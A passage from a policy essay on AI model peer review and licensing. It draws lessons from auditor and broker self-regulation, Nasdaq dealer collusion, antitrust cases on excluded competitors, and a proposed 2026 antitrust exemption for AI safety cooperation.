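More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients then left this market, according to *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011). Löhlein estimates that almost half of all small audit firms left between 2002 and 2004. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004) found only 47 local and regional firms that announced in 2002 and 2003 that they would stop auditing listed companies. That count is lower because it covered only firms whose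 departure appeared in company filings about auditors' resignations.

Fixed costs probably explain many of the departures. The typical firm in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff and one listed client. The registration form could take a small firm more than 100 hours, and a firm with one listed client could not spread that work across others. But Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at once, and auditors also faced more legal risk after Enron, so the timing of the departures doesn't show how many firms left because of inspections.

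DeFond and Lennox concluded that the firms that left were worse than those that stayed. They had more often avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and their reviews and inspections had found more severe problems. Their former clients got stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the next year. On this evidence, the new system improved auditing partly by driving out bad auditors.

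Part of that evidence can be read another way, because a small firm already planning to leave had little reason to pay for a review or comply with new rules. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, avoided this problem by measuring how much clients' profits depended on managers' own estimates and how often clients later had to correct their accounts. By these measures, the small auditors that left were no worse than the small ones that took over their clients. Both studies can be right, because a firm's poor procedures may not make its clients' accounts less accurate. Whether the public gained from the departures is therefore still in dispute.

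The effect on competition seems to have been modest. Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues found in *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets* that the Big Four's share of all audit fees stayed stable from 2003 to 2023. The number of firms registered with the PCAOB fell sharply after 2010, but most of those that left had audited few listed companies or none. When GAO surveyed almost 600 listed companies, large ones reported few choices of auditor, while most small ones were satisfied with their choices. The Big Four still audit 89.5% of the largest listed companies, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, but few of the firms that left could have competed for that work.

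The new system may have made it harder for a good small firm to prove its quality. The PCAOB published faults in particular audits, but it gave no overall grade and kept criticism of a firm's internal controls secret if the firm fixed the problem within a year. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 PCAOB reports and found that clients did not react to them. They attribute this to the missing information. But Löhlein cites later studies that found auditors with bad reports lost clients. If the government or a standards body examines AI models, publishing a summary of each result would give small developers something to show customers.

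### Why FINRA has fewer members

Unlike auditors, stockbrokers cannot choose who reviews them, because they must belong to FINRA. FINRA dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

By FINRA's count, membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 4,150 in 2013 and 3,300 in 2023. Roughly nine in ten are small, which FINRA defines as having no more than 150 registered brokers. Only a few hundred members are larger, so most of the firms that disappeared must have been small.

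Small brokerages often blame the cost of compliance for FINRA's shrinking membership, which is plausible for the same reason as in auditing. But commissions had also been falling for decades, and the 2008 financial crisis closed some firms and pushed others into mergers. The membership shrank faster in the years around the crisis than it did later. Many brokers also became investment advisers, who charge a fee for advice and are regulated by the SEC or a state instead of FINRA. The number of advisers registered with the SEC rose from under 11,000 in 2013 to more than 15,000 in 2023. Some brokers may have switched to escape FINRA and others because customers preferred to pay fees, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

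The merger also reduced small firms' power. Under the NASD's rules, each member had one vote regardless of size, so small firms could outvote large ones. Under the new by-laws, small firms elect three of the ten industry members of FINRA's board, large firms elect three and medium-sized firms elect one. The other three seats are reserved for particular kinds of business. Members approved the change and each received $35,000. Equal numbers for small and large firms are defensible because large firms employ most brokers, but small firms gave up control of the vote in return for a guaranteed minority of the seats.

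### The odd-eighths case

The worst failure of stockbrokers' self-regulation concerned prices. In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq quoted share prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Each dealer posted a price at which it would buy and a higher one at which it would sell, and kept the difference, called the spread.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths of a dollar. This kept the spread between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 lost $250. Selling at $20.125 would have halved the loss. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or the other usual influences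 on spreads, and they asked whether the dealers were colluding without an open agreement.

Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. Within days, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco, Amgen and Apple shares began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. The change was too sudden to be explained by outside factors such as a fall in costs, which strengthened the case for collusion. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

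The NASD owned Nasdaq and also regulated its dealers. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had seen signs of the problem years earlier and failed to act, because the dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC also criticised the NASD for policing some small firms with unusual zeal and making admission harder for some of them than its written rules allowed. These firms used an automatic order system to trade against the dealers whom the NASD had treated leniently. Thomas notes that the SEC then required the NASD to bring more outsiders onto its board, including members of the public.

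### Is FINRA too easy on large firms?

Similar complaints continue. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

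FINRA says all its members must follow its rules, regardless of their size or business model. Its enforcement chief made this point in 2021, when FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty until then. The penalty was about 7% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, large enough to matter to the company. But Robinhood was a newcomer, so the case isn't evidence against the complaint about long-established banks.

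Critics also point out that FINRA can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG isn't a neutral observer, because it advises law firms in disputes over investments. The rule gives a brokerage one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, so the absence of labels could mean that the threat led brokerages to do so, or equally that FINRA was reluctant to act.

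Public agencies can favour large firms too. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018), in *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors*, studied cases from 1996 to 2009. They found that the SEC was significantly less likely to charge one of the largest auditors than a smaller one, after allowing for how serious the violation was. When it did charge one of the largest auditors, it was less likely to impose the harsher penalties. Moving AI reviews from the industry to the government would therefore not guarantee equal treatment.

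### What would apply to a dozen AI labs?

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. He argues that a small membership is easier to supervise because a fraudster like Bernie Madoff, whose firm was a FINRA member, cannot hide among thousands of others. He is right that hiding is harder in a small group, but being one of only five giant auditors did not prevent Andersen's misconduct. Its failure also left clients with only four giant auditors to choose from. Suspending one of a dozen AI labs would cut off many customers at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it.

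AI labs would find it harder to copy the auditors' ban on reciprocal reviews. Among 1,200 firms, a reviewer might never depend on the firm it had criticised. If every AI lab tests every other lab's models, as Musk suggests, all the reviews are reciprocal. Twelve labs could avoid this by each reviewing the next in a ring, but a lab that received a harsh review could still retaliate through a supply contract or a vote on the standards.

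Outsiders would also need much longer to judge whether the reviews were honest. Twelve labs that each released three models a year would produce 36 opinions a year, so matching Hilary and Lennox's sample would take about 28 years. If bad opinions were as rare as they were in auditing, there would be one or two a year. Reviewers would have to publish their tests and reasons, because nobody could judge their honesty from the totals.

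Small brokerages protect themselves by electing members of the board. Small AI developers could not do the same under most AI plans, because they would not be members. Giving them a seat would require letting non-members vote for it, perhaps any developer that had released a model of a certain size.

The number of small auditors that left may be a poor guide to how many AI developers would leave. Most of those auditors could give up one or two listed clients and keep the rest of their business. A startup whose only product is a frontier model has no other business, so it would try harder to stay, and its failure would remove a larger share of the competition.

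## Would competition law allow peer review, and would it protect outsiders?

Peer review raises two concerns under American competition law, usually called antitrust law. Labs that test one another's models might also agree on when to launch or how fast to develop, leaving customers with fewer or later products, or they might use the arrangement to shut out a competitor. Joint testing can be legal, but agreed delays are legally suspect, and an excluded developer can get help from the law only slowly.

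### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Two labs that agree to postpone their launches might violate this ban, but a lab that postpones a launch on its own does not.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less are illegal per se, which means a court will not consider the companies' reasons for them. An agreement between OpenAI and Google to charge $30 a month would fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. If OpenAI and Google agreed to use the same jailbreak test, for example, a court would ask how it affected price, quality and choice. In such cases, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that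 they could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

Customers and competitors who lose money because of an antitrust violation can recover three times their loss. If 50 million subscribers showed that an illegal slowdown had made their subscriptions worth $1 less a month for six months, their loss would be $300 million and the labs would owe $900 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the prospect of years in court deters labs even from cooperation that judges might eventually allow.

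Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs would therefore struggle to defend an agreed delay by saying that competition makes AI dangerous. They could more easily defend a shared test, because reliable safety information helps customers choose between products.

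### When would reviewers be colluding?

In the earlier example of a launch planned for 1 March, one reviewer objects on 24 February. If the developer reads the objection and decides alone to wait until April, the labs have not agreed on a delay. Musk's plan leaves this decision to the developer. If the labs had instead promised in advance to hold back any model that two of them considered unsafe, that promise would be an agreement between competitors about when to sell their products. A court might treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering the danger the model posed.

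Felstead finds the same pattern in a published proposal for labs to pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities. The legal risk is low if pauses are purely voluntary and high if labs formally agree to pause. It falls in between if each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, because one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work. He mainly argues that the features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm promises, checks and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

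The planned Standards Authority could face this problem if its members promised not to release models that failed its tests. The members could reply that courts usually judge product standards by their effects. That argument is reasonable for a test with a published pass mark, but weaker for a general promise to develop more slowly.

Peer review could also weaken competition even if labs promise each other nothing. Labs that regularly learn competitors' launch plans through early access could begin to time their own launches to match without discussing it. Nasdaq dealers similarly avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Separate review teams would reduce this risk.

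Fear of antitrust law may already have limited joint testing. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that this fear could explain why the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, though protecting trade secrets would have been reason enough. Evidence from the Frontier Model Forum is more direct. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that members had not even discussed how to counter distillation by Chinese labs because of antitrust concerns. The members would benefit from looser rules, but they don't obviously gain from avoiding that discussion.

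### Five cases about excluded competitors

The Supreme Court has decided several cases about private bodies that shut out a competitor, but it has not ruled on an AI safety scheme.

**Radiant Burners (1961)** concerned a safety seal that the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner makers, gave to gas burners it had tested and approved. Radiant Burners said the association had twice refused its burner, although it was safer and more efficient than some approved ones, and that the tests were not objective. The utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers could not use them. Lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the loss of one small manufacturer did not harm the public. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas was illegal per se if the company could prove it.

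A startup could still sell its model if a group of labs ran a safety review and only refused to approve it. But if the group included the large cloud companies and they agreed not to host unapproved models, the startup's case would look much more like Radiant's.

**Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963)** concerned procedure. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, was not a member of the exchange but relied on private telephone wires to firms that were. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him, without warning or a hearing, and refused to tell him why. His business shrank. The exchange argued that federal securities law gave it the job of policing its members. The court accepted that this law could excuse some conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, but only as far as self-regulation required. It held the exchange liable because self-regulation did not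 require cutting off a dealer without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

An AI body with its own legal duties would be wise to give a rejected developer all three. The court also noted that the SEC could not review the exchange's decision, and said the case would be different if some other form of review existed.

**Hydrolevel (1982)** is the closest of the five to a biased safety warning. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had just won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman prepared a reply implying that it did not, and McDonnell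 & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had appeared to speak for it, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it.

An AI standards body could likewise have to pay damages if a volunteer from one lab used the body's name to condemn a competitor's model. This gives the body a strong reason to keep competitors out of decisions about particular products. Musk's plan has no such body, so a developer would have to sue the reviewing lab. If a lab issued a false warning alone, section 1, which covers agreements, might not apply, and the developer would have to rely on other laws, such as those on false statements about a product.

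**Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985)** made these cases harder to win. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest bought goods through a cooperative and shared its profits. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same price but lost its share of the profits. The court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something Pacific needed to compete. It also held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal, because no law had given this cooperative the special role that securities law gave the exchange.

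The Frontier Model Forum could rely on this case if it turned away a small applicant. The applicant would first have to show that it could not compete without the Forum's threat warnings. That would be difficult today, since developers outside the Forum, including Musk's xAI, sell models that compete with those of its members. A peer-review group whose approval every bank and hospital demanded would have a weaker defence.

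**Allied Tube (1988)** was about a rigged vote. The National Fire Protection Association published an electrical code that many governments adopted. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes for electrical wiring, asked the association to approve them. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal. Allied's recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

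Allied argued that the code was in effect a law and that companies may lobby for laws that suit them. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was private and its voters had money at stake. The damages covered only the sales that Indian Head lost because of the stigma of rejection, including sales in places where governments allowed its pipes. An AI developer could therefore have a claim if competitors rigged a vote on a standard and the result frightened off customers, even if no law kept its model off the market. The court added that a private standard can help competition when it rests on expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it.

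The main weakness of this protection is that it is slow. Silver lost his wires in 1959 and didn't win until 1963, and Indian Head waited from the vote in 1980 until 1988. Hydrolevel's trouble began in 1971, and by the time it won in the Supreme Court, it had sold its assets for scrap. A judge can halt the exclusion while a case continues, but only if the developer quickly shows that it is likely to win. A startup with enough money for four months could go bankrupt before trial. Large damages awards may still protect other startups by making the next standards body more careful.

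A 2004 law already limits the risk that standards bodies face under competition law. If a body tells the government about its standards work, a court must judge that work by its effects, and a body that loses a case owes its victims only their actual losses, not three times as much. To qualify, it needs open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures and an appeals process. The Standards Authority could therefore get some protection without new legislation by adopting some of the safeguards that small developers need, though the law would not protect the companies taking part.

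### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These positions are compatible if they refer to different activities, because labs can compare test methods now at little legal risk, while an agreement to slow down might need a waiver.

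Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. They also say slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination back to the July letter by lab employees. The subscribers object to the companies making a private agreement, not to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules or an exemption.

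The subscribers will have to prove that such an agreement exists. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything, and antitrust law does not punish companies for asking the government to regulate them. The subscribers would also have to show that development slowed and that they lost something as a result. Their suit would be much stronger if the labs' internal messages showed them trading promises about launch dates. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, though, when it comes less than a week after a public discussion, as this one did.

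Federal officials were wary of a waiver. On 15 September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was describing the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse".

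The antitrust agencies have not filled the gap with guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They later asked the public what new guidelines should say, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security reported that they had issued nothing on AI security as of early August. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, longer than a review before release would last.

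In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts on whether labs need an exemption. Most respondents opposed one but thought guidance would help. One opponent said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the 1978 engineers' case and warned that if officials began to weigh safety against competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh many other social goals too. The Chamber did not name the experts or count their votes, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists hold each view.

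Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The main counterargument is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so subscribers, competitors and states could still sue. The government faced the same problem when companies wanted to share information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to such sharing, but companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption.

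European law also restricts agreements between competitors and could apply to labs that sell their models in Europe. An American waiver would not bind the European Union's top competition official, who argued in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### What the proposed exemption would do

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced an exemption on 23 July, before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, serious hacking, theft by China and loss of control over an AI system. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about these dangers. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, provided they first told the Justice Department which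 danger they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

The second permission is broader in the July bill than in an earlier draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected exchanges of information meant to coordinate delays, whereas the July bill also protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill at an earlier stage. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records no action on the separate Senate bill beyond its introduction.

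Musk's peer review would mostly fall under the first permission, because rival labs would be testing for weapons knowledge and deception. Reviews for ordinary fraud or bad medical advice might not be covered. Companies relying on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their action served another purpose. A lab whose reviewers passed a competitor's launch date to its sales team would probably lose the protection.

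Supporters say the bill would help small developers as well as large ones. An article in Just Security argues that an unclear law deters startups more because they have less money for legal advice. The Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and the exemption would let smaller developers set up their own exchange. People who helped to shape the bill wrote the article, but this argument is sound. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that labs able to cooperate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

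The bill protects outsiders better from unfair information sharing than from an agreed delay. Its permission to share information does not allow boycotts, price-fixing or attempts at monopoly, but that limit does not mention the permission to agree on delays. Suppose four labs, two of which also sell cloud computing, agree not to deploy models above a certain biology score for six months. Those two labs then refuse to host a startup's model that exceeds the score. The startup could sue, and the labs would have to prove that their only real purpose was safety. If they succeeded, the startup would get nothing, even if it had lost most of its customers because of the agreement.

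The startup might not know what the labs had agreed, because the bill keeps their notices to the Justice Department secret. The department could ask a court to stop a protected agreement, but only by showing that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough. Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely" because companies carry the burden of proof. That burden should deter an obvious conspiracy, but it does less to stop a sincere safety agreement that ruins a small competitor.

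Congress could fix much of this by extending the ban on boycotts to agreed delays and requiring a published summary of each notice. It could also limit how long each agreement lasts and let the department object to any that restricted competition more than safety required.

### Replacing the lawsuit with an appeal

Even with an exemption, an excluded developer can get help if an agency has the power to correct the body's mistakes. In 1975, after Silver's case, Congress strengthened the SEC's power to review what stock exchanges and similar bodies do. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can now appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must overturn a refusal that burdens competition without a good reason under securities law, and can order FINRA to admit the firm.

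Thomas would give AI developers a similar right of appeal, and the statute creating his organisation would shield its members from antitrust claims over setting common safety rules. A rejected developer would lose the chance to bring such a claim but gain a quicker and cheaper hearing. If the exclusion had cost it $20 million, winning an antitrust case could bring $60 million many years later. An appeal might get it admitted within months but would probably not recover the $20 million. Admission is usually worth more than later damages to a startup that needs to launch its model.

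This trade-off is worthwhile only if the agency does its job. In another 1975 case, the Supreme Court held that investors could not use antitrust law to challenge stock exchanges' fixed commissions, because the SEC had authority over them. The commissions were price-fixing, and investors had paid them for generations before the SEC abolished them that year. An AI agency that deferred to the large labs could leave outsiders worse off than having no agency, because its authority might block their antitrust lawsuits. The law creating the agency should therefore require it to consider competition when it hears appeals.

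A developer excluded by the Standards Authority would have no agency to appeal to, but it would keep all its rights under antitrust law. If the Authority's members later obtained an exemption without accepting supervision, the developer could lose its antitrust remedy and still have no agency to appeal to.

### Refusal by a licensing agency

The Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies, and it does not stop companies from lobbying them for rules that hurt competitors. A developer that was refused a licence would therefore rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agencies' decisions. A judge can cancel a refusal that is arbitrary, breaks the agency's own rules or ignores important evidence, and can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. The judge would usually send the application back to the agency for a new decision rather than grant the licence,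 and cannot award damages under this law. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, such as whether a model gives dangerous help with biology.

The table compares what an excluded developer could do under each system.

| System | Where the developer can turn | What it can win | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary peer review or standards body | Federal court, under antitrust law | An end to the exclusion and three times its losses | It must usually prove harm to competition, and a case takes years |
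| The same, with the July bill's exemption | Federal court | The same, unless the members prove a safety purpose | Notices of agreed delays are secret |
| Compulsory self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, its supervising agency, then federal court | Admission or a new decision | The agency may favour the large labs, and damages are unlikely |
| Licensing under a statute | Any appeal within the agency, then federal court | A new decision | Judges defer to technical experts, and there are no damages |
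| De facto licensing | Mainly the officials themselves | Whatever they agree to | There may be no formal decision to challenge |

A developer denied a government license would need to show only that the agency had treated it unlawfully. To win an antitrust suit against a private peer review group, it would usually have to prove that its exclusion harmed the whole market. The lighter burden under licensing would be a large advantage for a small company, whose disappearance might barely affect prices.

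The informal system of 2026 offers much less legal protection. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but officials could describe the delay as the company's own choice, so a court might have found no government decision to review. Anthropic received an order under export-control powers, but Congress has exempted most decisions under those powers from the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the government's authority.
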